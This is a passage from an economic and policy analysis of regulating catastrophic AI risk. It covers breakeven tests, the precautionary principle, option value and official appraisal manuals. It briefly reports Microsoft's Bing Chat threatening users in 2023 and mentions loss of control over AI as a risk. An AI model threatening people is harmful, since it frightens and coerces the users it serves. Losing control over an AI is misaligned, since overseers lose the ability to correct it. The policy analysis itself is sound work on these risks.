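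The result depends more on the size of the lost benefits than on anything in the compliance estimates. Suppose a rule reduced British GDP, roughly £3 trillion a year, by 0.1% for ten years. The discounted loss would be about £26 billion, more than three times the official net cost of the central regulator. The reduction in probability needed to break even would rise to about 2.5 percentage points for the 1% disaster and to 1 in 4,000 for extinction. If AI speeds up medical research, delay would also directly cause deaths. Broughel gives the example of golden rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, European-style precaution delayed it by up to ten years.

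But McGinnis compares the certain benefits of AI as a whole with the uncertain benefits of regulating it. He should instead consider the benefits that a particular rule would remove, which are also uncertain. A duty to test a model during development might not delay anything, while a ban on training larger models could remove large benefits. His claim that the danger is not imminent also looks weaker now than when he published it, before the release of ChatGPT. Thompson reports that in 2020 forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2043, and that by June 2025 they expected it in 2033.

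The argument about hostile states is stronger, because it concerns the risk itself. If a rule slows careful developers and leaves careless ones alone, p₁ could be higher than p₀, and no value placed on life, however high, would justify the rule. Broughel makes the same point about pauses and bans. He concludes that governments should rely by default on markets and on society's ability to recover, partly because this approach is better in four of his eight scenarios and prevention is clearly better in none. Counting scenarios is a poor way to decide, because the scenarios aren't equally likely or equally serious, and a society can't recover from extinction. Broughel does accept strict controls where a danger is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens.

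### Precaution as another way to decide

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, is the main alternative to weighing expected costs and benefits. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) distinguishes three versions. Under the weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is uncertain. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The strongest prohibits the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur.

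Druzin and colleagues argue that the human right to life in international law already requires states to apply the precautionary principle to the risk of extinction from AI. They would also make developers show that they understand a product's dangers, including any existential threat, before selling it. They accept that the principle's legal meaning remains unclear and that shifting the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift it in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

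Critics usually object that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries some risk. A ban on advanced AI would prevent one kind of catastrophe but might prevent a cure for another, so the principle would forbid both the AI and the ban. Phillips-Robins rejects precaution for this reason, and because American agencies are too committed to cost-benefit analysis to abandon it. Some technology advocates propose the opposite, an "innovation principle" under which speculative harms should never hold back concrete benefits. This has the same flaw, because it ignores the damage done if those harms turn out to be real.

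The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability no one can estimate. According to Farber, he has suggested several degrees of caution, from taking unlikely disasters into account, to paying for a margin of safety, to trying to eliminate the worst case. More recently he has supported maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, with limits to keep it sensible.

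Those limits are necessary. If "worst case" means the worst possible event, maximin rejects any rule that makes a disaster less likely without ruling it out, because the disaster could still happen and the rule would add its own cost. If it means the worst plausible estimate of the risk, maximin is Farber's scoring method with α set to 1. In the earlier example, it then supports the £7.5 billion rule if the worst estimate is a 5% chance of disaster but not if it is 1%, so an agency using maximin still has to judge how large the risk might be.

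Kaivanto shows that the weak version of the principle is compatible with cost-benefit analysis. A regulator should compare the expected cost of blocking a safe technology with that of allowing a harmful one. It should restrict the technology without waiting for proof if wrongly allowing it would be far more costly, and let it go ahead if wrongly blocking it would be far more costly. When neither cost is far greater, the regulator should wait and monitor. This middle range widens as the available science gets better at distinguishing safe technologies from harmful ones.

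When the science can't distinguish the two at all, the middle range disappears and the regulator chooses the option with the smaller expected cost. In the British example, if the central regulator would completely prevent the disaster that kills 1% of the population, creating the regulator wrongly wastes £7.5 billion, and wrongly doing without it costs £1.34 trillion minus the £7.5 billion saved. The regulator is therefore worth having if the probability of the disaster is above 0.56%, the same threshold as in the breakeven test.

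Weak precaution and expected value therefore recommend the same thing when analysts include the catastrophe in both. They seem to conflict mainly because official analyses leave it out. Stronger versions of precaution do differ from expected value, because they treat some losses as too serious to trade against any amount of money. Kaivanto doubts that even the weak version can work well for general-purpose AI models, because they have so many uses that the cost of either mistake is very hard to estimate.

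## Does irreversible harm argue for regulating now or for waiting?

A breakeven test compares adopting a rule now with never adopting it, but governments can also decide later, when they know more. British officials used this reasoning in 2023 when they argued that the government could start with small changes and legislate later if needed. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". It can be a reason to delay a rule, because rules are hard to repeal, or to adopt one early, because some harms cannot be undone.

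### Where option value comes from

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, introduced the idea for decisions that destroy something nobody can replace. Take a forest that a government could clear for farmland. Clearing it is worth £100 million. Preserving it is worth £160 million if it contains valuable species and £20 million if it doesn't, with equal probability. The expected value of preservation is £90 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours clearing. But suppose a survey will settle the question within a year. A government that waits can keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one:

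½ × £160 million + ½ × £100 million = £130 million

Waiting is worth £30 million more than clearing at once, ignoring the lost year of farming. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines this gain as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate choice. The gain comes from expected values alone, so it does not depend on risk aversion. If the survey would reveal nothing, the gain is zero.

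Economists studying business investment developed a separate theory of option value. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that companies usually can't recover money they have put into a project but can often postpone investing. In a 1994 book, he and Avinash Dixit argued that a company that invests gives up the option to wait and should count this loss as part of the project's cost. A factory with a small expected profit may therefore be worth postponing.

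Both theories support delaying an irreversible step, but the decision to adopt a safety rule involves two such steps. In Pindyck (1998), *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, the two "work in opposite directions". Companies can't recover what they spend on equipment to meet a rule, which is a reason to delay it, but pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to adopt it early. In debates about AI, "waiting" can therefore mean delaying regulation or delaying deployment, and the same theory supports both.

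Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Option value depends on a narrower sense, in which an act is irreversible if it removes a choice that the government may later want. A fraud victim may never get the money back, but the government can still act against the next fraud. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous AI model (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies.

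### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 200 that AI has a 10% chance of causing. The government will know next year whether the danger is real. The rule passes an ordinary analysis, because it costs 10 and prevents an expected harm of 20.

A government that waits pays for the rule only if the danger turns out to be real. But some of the harm may happen first. If that share is s, the expected cost of waiting is:

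0.1 × (200s + 10) = 20s + 1

If none of the harm happens in the meantime, waiting costs 1, compared with 10 for acting now. Waiting stays cheaper until s reaches 0.45, where both cost 10, and above that acting now is cheaper.

The example favours waiting in two ways. It assumes that the evidence is certain to arrive, and that a government that acts now and later repeals the rule recovers nothing. Let q be the probability that the evidence arrives by next year, and r the share of the rule's cost that repeal would save if the danger turned out not to be real. If no evidence arrives, a government that has waited adopts the rule next year anyway. The dividing line is then:

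s = 0.45 × q × (1 − r)

| Assumptions | Waiting is cheaper if s is below |
|---|---|
| Evidence is certain, repeal saves nothing | 0.45 |
| Evidence has a 50% chance of arriving | 0.225 |
| Repeal saves half the cost | 0.225 |
| Both of these changes | 0.11 |
| Evidence is certain, repeal saves nothing, but the harm is 2,000 | 0.045 |

The last row matters most for AI. When the possible harm is very large compared with the cost of the rule, waiting makes sense only if almost none of the harm can happen before the rule takes effect. That period includes the time a government needs to find the evidence and then pass and enforce a law. British officials accepted in 2023 that there would be a delay but did not estimate how much harm could happen during it.

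### How much sunk costs can justify waiting

Pindyck's 1998 model allows the harm from each unit of pollution to drift up or down unpredictably over time. An ordinary analysis would adopt a rule once this harm reached some threshold. If the rule's cost is entirely sunk, the government should wait until the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that threshold. When the harm has no expected trend:

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2i/σ²)

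Here i is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm varies from year to year. At a discount rate of 4%, the multiplier is 1.4 if σ is 10%, 2 if σ is 20%, and 3.7 if σ is 40%. So with moderate uncertainty, the government should wait until the harm is twice as bad as an ordinary analysis would require. Longer-lasting pollution lowers the ordinary threshold but does not change the multiplier.

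This strongly supports waiting, as does other work on the environment. According to the economist Charles Sims, sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best timing more than irreversible damage does. But Pindyck's model is a poor guide to a disaster that happens all at once, because it assumes that harm builds up gradually and that each year of delay adds only a little more.

Few researchers have measured option value, and their results vary widely. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn more before deciding at over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup. None of the official AI analyses described above includes an estimate of option value.

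### Slow adoption while society learns

Daron Acemoglu, whose low estimate of AI's productivity gains was the Productivity Commission's starting point, has also modelled how fast an economy should adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), each industry can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. In the model, there is a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster happens at a random date, after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the new technology at that point can't switch back to the old one. Each industry that can't switch back suffers damage worth one to five times its output.

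Each year without a disaster makes the danger less likely. After t years, its probability is:

0.2e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

This falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do least damage and add others as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

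A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it can do is larger than its output. This result follows because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology come far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

The model also assumes that both technologies are equally good at first, so early adopters have little to gain. With growth of 2.6%, its formula implies that no industry should switch for about 18 years. If the new technology started 20% better, the first industries would switch after about three years, but full adoption would still take about 35 years. The conclusion that adoption should take decades therefore does not depend on this assumption.

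The answer depends largely on how society learns about AI's risks. The economic model always treats a year without a disaster as evidence of safety. But in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. AI developers also keep replacing their models, and one model's safe record is weak evidence that a much stronger successor will be safe.

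The learning also happens over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the same about irreversible development. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because some harms may appear only once people use it.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this, but regulators would need detailed information about the damage. A simpler policy would let low-damage industries choose freely and keep the technology out of the others until a set date. Such a delay would be hard to apply to general-purpose AI after its release, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

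### Learning about harm through use

The opposite assumption about learning can reverse the advice. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a government learns whether AI is harmful only by allowing people to use it. Wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to show up before the second.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The table shows how much use the government should allow in the first period. Some thresholds in Gans's draft contain algebra mistakes, so the table's figures come directly from the draft's payoff equations.

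| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

At a 28% chance of harm, the expected damage in the first period is 1.12, which is more than the benefit of 1. A government that would learn nothing from adopting AI should therefore refuse it. If adoption is reversible, a full trial has an expected loss of 0.12 in the first period but reveals whether AI is safe. There is a 72% chance that it is, so the expected benefit in the second period is 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.65. If adoption is irreversible, the best policy is a partial rollout.

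Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without any public use. Learning is then no reason to speed up adoption, and if adoption is irreversible there may be a reason to delay it.

His argument is convincing for harms that depend on how people behave. A laboratory test may not show whether chatbots make students less willing to study, for example. He focuses mainly on problems such as job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and leaves catastrophic risk largely aside. Learning through use works badly for catastrophic risk, because the first evidence of harm may be the catastrophe itself. The model also assumes that a government can stop all use as soon as it sees the harm, which isn't possible once a developer has published an AI system's weights.

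Gans suggests ways to limit the harm from a mistake. Governments could invest in cybersecurity and in tools against misinformation before they know whether they need them. They could also fund research into different types of AI, so that a safer alternative exists if the dominant one proves harmful.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The company learns both from use and from the passage of time, and may know more than the regulator. It tends to scale up too fast because it bears only part of the harm or receives an unusually large share of the gains.

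Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how much the technology can grow in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives, rather than by taxing the technology or setting a permanent cap. This holds whatever the company knows and however far its interests differ from society's within the model's limits. If the company expands the technology as fast as the cap allows, it follows the path the regulator would have chosen. If it expands more slowly, it does so to keep the option of stopping, which also benefits society.

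Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace. This makes it more credible than a threat to impose strict rules later.

The proof requires the company to lose something when the technology harms society, even if it loses less than everyone else. A company that profited from a harmful product would have no reason to slow down when it saw warning signs. The regulator must also be able to measure how far the technology has scaled. The model gives no figure for the right limit.

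### Risk ceilings and deadlines

Delay may also give researchers time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much this is worth when nobody knows how productive safety research is. (This is Li Gan, not Joshua Gans.)

In the model, a government promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay no new AI capability by more than 12 months, so that a rival does not take the lead. Without a rule, it would take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything.

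Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take almost three months, and the whole task would take at least 17.2 months. The developer has at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. The promises are therefore compatible only if safety research is at least 17.2 ÷ 30 = 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

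One way to keep both promises is to do safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. This is possible in the model because computing power quadruples each year. A developer that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to achieve both promised results, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version of the policy needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1% of the value.

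The 75% and most of the other inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so these results are not forecasts. The model does show why a pause is not enough by itself. If safety research is too unproductive, the government must accept either more danger or a longer delay.

Developers can also improve safety without slowing development. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, and delays no new capability. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the period.

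### The case for not legislating yet

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the clearest option-value argument against early AI laws. It argues that regulators have a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. On this view, an analysis of a new rule should include the flexibility lost as well as the rule's immediate costs and benefits.

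Rinehart adds that the government already has powers it can use while it waits. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and points to consumer protection law and product recalls. He accepts that the government's flexibility leaves companies uncertain about future rules, but thinks badly designed state laws would be worse.

The argument is sound but incomplete, and it suits harms that existing law can handle. Rinehart counts the flexibility that a rule would remove but leaves out the choices that irreversible harm would remove. In the worked example, this amounts to assuming that s is small. Existing law also deals mostly with harm that has already happened, and a regulator can't recall a copied AI model the way it can recall a faulty car.

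He also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Dangers inside a company are hard to detect without some duty to report them, so his point supports reporting rules more than it supports passing no laws.

A decision not to regulate can also be hard to reverse. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) opposed the ban partly because Congress would be unlikely to repeal it or replace the state laws; Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Keeping policy flexible is therefore a reason to oppose such a ban as well as premature rules.

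### Building capacity before writing strict rules

Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that early rules are often badly designed and hard to change. But they think governments must start preparing now, because it takes years to hire experts, set up secure testing and create suitable legal powers. A government that starts only when the danger is obvious may be too late to respond well.

They want governments to require reports from frontier developers and, later, audits. They also want governments to protect whistleblowers, test AI models, and help companies protect model weights from theft. They prefer definitions that an agency can update. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

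In the worked example, a government with experts and access to information is more likely to notice a danger, which raises q, and can respond sooner, which lowers s. Building this capacity is better than simply waiting, as long as a warning comes before the disaster.

The essay is weakest on spending. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount because, they argue, even a 5% chance of improving the transition to advanced AI would justify the cost. This resembles the arguments from tiny probabilities that cost-benefit analysts distrust. It also gives a treasury no way to choose between ten more model evaluators and a new reporting system, since it seems to justify both at any price.

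They acknowledge that agencies with more power may use it too early or abuse it. They propose democratic oversight in response and deliberately leave out new emergency powers. This reduces the danger of abuse, but a government could then have excellent information about an imminent disaster and no quick legal way to act.

### Reporting duties as a source of evidence

Casper and colleagues make a narrower argument for rules about how developers work, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt these duties, because they produce evidence, though it may be a reason to postpone limits on what developers can do with AI.

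Companies may not volunteer the information a government is waiting for. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, but Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting known dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. If companies avoid recording dangers, the government may wait for years and learn very little.

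They list 15 measures that would produce evidence. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine and the UK one. Since then, California has begun to require safety plans from frontier developers.

Reporting duties also seem cheap. The abandoned federal reporting rule would have cost the companies it covered roughly $1 million a year in total. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending an email every few months.

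The worked example gives a rough idea of what such a duty could be worth. Suppose a fifth of the harm would happen during a year's wait, and there is a 50% chance that evidence arrives. The expected cost of waiting is then 9.5, almost as much as the cost of adopting the rule now. If a reporting duty raises the chance of evidence to 90%, the expected cost of waiting falls to 5.9. The duty is therefore worth up to 3.6, more than a third of the cost of the full rule.

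The increase from 50% to 90% is invented, and the real effect could be much smaller because developers may run weak tests or the government may not understand the results. A report also has no benefit if it would not change what the government does. Some object that reports could lead to stricter rules, but Casper and colleagues give a good answer, which is that elected governments should be free to act on evidence.

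### The facts that would decide the timing

Most of the disagreement is about facts that governments could investigate.

| Question | Answer that favours waiting | Answer that favours a rule now | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm could happen before a later rule took effect? | Very little | Much of it, or all at once | Time from past warnings to enforcement |
| Would waiting reveal the danger? | Yes, through tests or limited use | No, or only through a disaster | How well tests before release predicted later incidents |
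| How much would repeal save? | Little | Most of the cost | One-off and yearly compliance costs, and how often governments repeal such rules |
| Would slower development make AI safer? | No | Yes | How much safety research reduces measured risks |

The answer depends on the harm. Discrimination by hiring software hurts some people while the government waits, but it happens case by case, and regulators can learn from complaints. Existing law also offers some protection. It may therefore be reasonable to wait a year or two for better evidence before adding a detailed AI rule.

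Once a model that helps people make biological weapons is released, nobody can withdraw the copies, and the first clear evidence from public use could be an attack. Testing before release is the only safe way to find out whether a model has this ability, so a rule that requires tests has to come early. The same is true of loss of control if it could happen suddenly. If it would develop slowly, with smaller failures first, a government with good information would have more time before it had to regulate.

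The savings from repeal also vary between rules. A company that builds a quality management system for the AI Act can't recover the set-up and certification costs, which make up most of its first-year bill, so repeal would save only the yearly upkeep. A duty to test each new model has fewer set-up costs, so repealing it would save most of the expense. An expiry date would make repeal easier, because the rule would lapse unless legislators voted to keep it.

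## What do official manuals tell analysts to do about catastrophic and irreversible harm?

All four governments publish manuals on how to assess a proposed policy, and each manual covers at least some of the problems of rare disasters, irreversible harm and missing data. The British manual is HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which has supplements on particular topics. The European Commission has its Better Regulation guidelines of 2021 and a toolbox of 2023. Australian agencies follow the national impact analysis framework and the Office of Impact Analysis's practical guide of June 2026. American agencies follow Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued in 2003, revised in 2023 and then restored to its original form.

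### The four manuals compared

| | UK | EU | Australia | US (2003 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits without a price | Count or describe them; a rule can be worthwhile even if its monetised total is negative | Count or describe them; score the options against several criteria | Judge the order of magnitude; A$5.87 million per death prevented | Count or describe them; judge how much they matter |
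| Uncertain figures | Central estimate and range; some attention to rare extremes | Ranges and sensitivity tests | Rough estimates are enough at first | Ranges; formal probability analysis if yearly effects exceed $1 billion |
| Breakeven analysis | Compulsory for the preferred option; optional for unpriced benefits | Test whether other assumptions change the ranking | A similar sum helps decide whether to write an analysis | Expected if unpriced effects are likely to be important |
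| Irreversibility | Decision trees and real options | Precautionary measures, open to later review | Left to separate notes | Real options, mainly as a reason to consider delay |
| Discount rate | 3.5%, falling to 2.5%; 1.5% for life and health | 3% | 7%, tested at 3% and 10% | 3% and 7%; a lower rate as an extra test for later generations |

British analysts have the most detailed advice. HM Treasury tells them not to reject a proposal merely because its monetised costs exceed its monetised benefits. It gives national security as an example of something they generally can't monetise, which would cover much of the concern about AI and weapons. They must also do a form of breakeven analysis by calculating "switching values", which show how far an assumption would have to change before the preferred option stopped being worthwhile. For an unpriced benefit, they can work out what it would have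 to be worth to justify the option, then explain whether that value is likely "based on past evidence", although there is little such evidence for a disaster that has never happened.

The advice on rare disasters is less detailed. HM Treasury warns that the usual ranges often miss "tail risks" such as a pandemic. For example, a 90th-percentile cost estimate leaves out anything with less than a one in ten chance of happening. But the Treasury only tells analysts to consider such risks "proportionately" and gives no method for doing so.

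The British supplement *Accounting for the effects of climate change* tells analysts to retest long-lived policies on the assumption that the world warms by 4°C by 2100, and to display the result prominently. Analysts therefore don't have to invent a bad scenario or agree on its probability. HM Treasury sets no such scenario for AI, so each department chooses its own worst case or leaves it out. Setting one official scenario, such as an AI-assisted biological attack of a stated size, would be an easy improvement.

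The British and American manuals both recommend real options analysis, which values the freedom to change course later. But they apply it mostly to spending that a government or company cannot recover. HM Treasury recommends the technique for projects that are hard to reverse after the initial investment, and Circular A-4 uses it to value delaying a rule. The circular also tells agencies to weigh the harm that delay might cause, but an analyst who follows either manual could still treat irreversibility mainly as a reason to wait.

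The EU pays more attention to irreversible harm. In a 2000 policy paper, the European Commission said that governments may act before the science is settled if they examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and review the measure as evidence arrives. This is close to the weak version of the precautionary principle. EU officials can therefore defend an early rule without a precise probability of harm, but they still have to compare it with the alternatives.

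The Australian guide's test for whether a proposal needs an analysis could wrongly exclude rules that reduce the risk of rare disasters. A proposal needs an analysis if it is likely to have economic and social effects worth A$200 million a year, which the Office of Impact Analysis equates with saving 34 lives. Suppose a rule cut the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 in 8,000, and the disaster would kill 280,000 Australians, about 1% of the population. The rule would save 35 lives a year on average, which is enough to meet the threshold. But in its example, the Office says a proposal probably falls short if it is "unlikely that more than 34 deaths could be avoided per year". In any given year this rule would almost certainly prevent no deaths, so an agency that read the wording literally would decide it fell short. Many AI rules would need an analysis anyway because of their compliance costs,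 and the Office suggests writing one in cases of real doubt.

### Discounting and the ten-year limit

British appraisal does contain a number for catastrophe, but it makes future benefits count for less. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the standard rate has three parts:

3.5% = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%)

The 0.5% is for impatience, and the last term reflects the expectation that people will be richer and so will value an extra pound less. The 1.0% is for "catastrophic risk". Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) write in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* that the 2003 Green Book defined this as the likelihood of an event so devastating that it wipes out all the returns from a policy. They add that the 2022 edition listed "technological disruption" among the risks that analysts do not normally include in an appraisal.

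The allowance makes sense for a bridge, which is worth less if a catastrophe may leave nobody to use it. It makes much less sense for a rule meant to prevent the catastrophe, because the formula treats the risk as fixed. The 1.0% alone removes about a quarter of the value of a benefit thirty years away. It also covers natural disasters and includes a small premium because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with national income. It is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction, which at 1% a year would reach 63% over a century.

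British analysts discount effects on life and health at only 1.5%, which greatly raises the value today of preventing distant disasters. HM Treasury commissioned an independent review of all these rates. The resulting *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended a standard rate of 3% but would allow 1.5% for "social insurance", meaning projects that protect society against severe systemic risks and bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing worst. The table shows the value today of preventing a future £100 loss under each set of rates.

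| Rates used | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 50 years | Loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, standard | £71 | £20 | £5 |
| UK, life and health | £86 | £50 | £28 |
| Freeman and Groom, standard | £74 | £25 | £8 |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | £86 | £52 | £34 |
| US 2003 text, 3% | £74 | £23 | £5 |
| US 2003 text, 7% | £51 | £3 | 12p |

At a flat discount rate of 3.5%, the British central AI regulator would break even if it reduced the chance of extinction a century from now by 1 in 570. At the official discount rates for life and health, a reduction of 1 in 4,900 would be enough.

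In practice, British analysts would rarely count harms in the distant future, because HM Treasury sets a ten-year horizon for regulations, compared with sixty years for a road. A disaster in the eleventh year is left out, whatever the discount rate. Departments can agree a longer period for proposals with effects beyond sixty years, such as vaccination programmes and nuclear waste storage. A department proposing an AI safety rule could make the same request, and the choice of horizon could matter much more than the discount rate.

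Freeman and Groom give pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism as examples of social insurance. A rule against AI-assisted biological attacks would be a similar example. Loss of control over AI is a less obvious one, because the lower discount rate is meant for projects whose benefits come in bad times, and loss of control might happen during an economic boom that AI had caused. Departments would have to persuade the Treasury each time they wanted to use the lower rate, which raises the present value of preventing a loss ten years away by only 16%.

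The advice on very large projects may be more useful for AI. HM Treasury tells analysts to leave GDP out of the comparison between options, since most proposals are too small to affect it. A rule that slowed AI across the economy or prevented a national disaster would be large enough to affect it. For "transformational" projects, Freeman and Groom want analysts to model the effect on people's welfare directly rather than use a standard table of discount rates.

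### Circular A-4: the 2003 text, the 2023 revision and the return to 2003

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 has no separate section on catastrophe, but its advice on breakeven analysis is the firmest of the four manuals. Under the circular, if unquantified effects are likely to be important, agencies should work out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. Its 3% discount rate is roughly what savers earned on government debt, and its 7% rate is the average return on private capital.

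The Biden administration published a draft revision in April 2023 and the final version that November. The final version replaced the two old rates with a single rate of 2%, which falls further for effects in the distant future. At 2%, a $100 loss in fifty years counts for $37, more than under either old rate. The revision also made it easier to count effects on people abroad, and let agencies account for people's willingness to pay extra to avoid very bad outcomes.

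A footnote in the draft encouraged agencies to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. Winter and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, welcomed the footnote but asked for much more. Agencies were supposed to cover all "important" effects "likely to result" from a rule. Winter and colleagues wanted the budget office to state that this included very unlikely catastrophes, and to set a minimum period for every analysis to cover. The first request seems clearly right, since "likely" would ordinarily exclude a 1% chance of disaster.

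They also wanted better guidance on irreversible outcomes, and gave the release of an AI model's weights as one example. The draft said that real options analysis might help and that delay could be especially costly when a rule protects against irreversible harm, but they thought this too brief for such an important subject. They asked that agencies give any rule that might affect catastrophic risk the full review normally reserved for the most expensive rules.

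Their most radical suggestion was a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. Part of the case for discounting is that money can earn a return, but no investment can bring back an extinct species. The usual objection, which Winter and colleagues acknowledge, is that a zero rate can justify endless delay. If a life saved next year counts as much as one saved now, and money set aside earns interest, a government can always save more lives by waiting another year. It is also hard to decide which harms should get the zero rate, because every death is irreversible. The final text kept the rate above zero.

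In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the 2023 text and reinstate the 2003 version. He did so in Executive Order 14192, which also requires agencies to remove ten rules for each new one. American agencies therefore went back to discount rates of 3% and 7%. They can still analyse a catastrophe, and they have stronger instructions than their British counterparts to do a breakeven calculation. But at 7%, a benefit fifty years away is worth less than a tenth of what it was worth at the 2023 rate.

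### Did the AI analyses follow the manuals?

British officials followed part of their manual. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2022), the edition in force when they wrote the 2023 analysis, covered sensitivity tests, effects that analysts can't quantify, switching values (breakeven calculations) and real options. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran the sensitivity tests but did not do a breakeven calculation or estimate the value of starting small and legislating later.

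The department and the European Commission both said they could not quantify much of the harm their rules would prevent. This is a fair reason for leaving that harm out of the totals, but it doesn't explain why they didn't do a breakeven calculation, which doesn't require an estimate of the harm.

Proportionality is a better defence for the British department. Manuals generally tell analysts not to spend more effort than a decision warrants, and officials expected to improve this document after consultation. That would excuse them from commissioning a large study of AI disasters, but not from doing a breakeven calculation.

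The Commission followed its own manual more closely. The toolbox lets officials score options against several criteria when they can't add up the benefits in euros, and they did this with plus signs. The method is legitimate, but officials who agree on every score can still disagree about whether a rule is worth €600 million.

In the United States, the abandoned reporting rule for frontier developers dates from September 2024, when the revised Circular A-4 applied. Its cost of roughly $1 million a year was far below the $200 million in yearly effects that then normally triggered a full analysis. As in Britain, a cheap rule against a very large danger can therefore avoid close study. Winter and colleagues' proposed change would have closed this gap.

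Australia's Productivity Commission was writing a policy inquiry, not an impact analysis of a particular rule. The manual's requirements will apply when an agency proposes an AI rule.

### Livermore's review of unregulated risks

Better manuals may not help much if agencies don't have to use them. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that the main obstacles in the United States are procedural. OIRA, the White House review office, examines only the rules that agencies choose to write, so nobody has to compare the costs and benefits of doing nothing. He accepts that the methods also have flaws. At a discount rate of 5%, for example, a trillion-dollar loss in five hundred years is valued at about $25 today.

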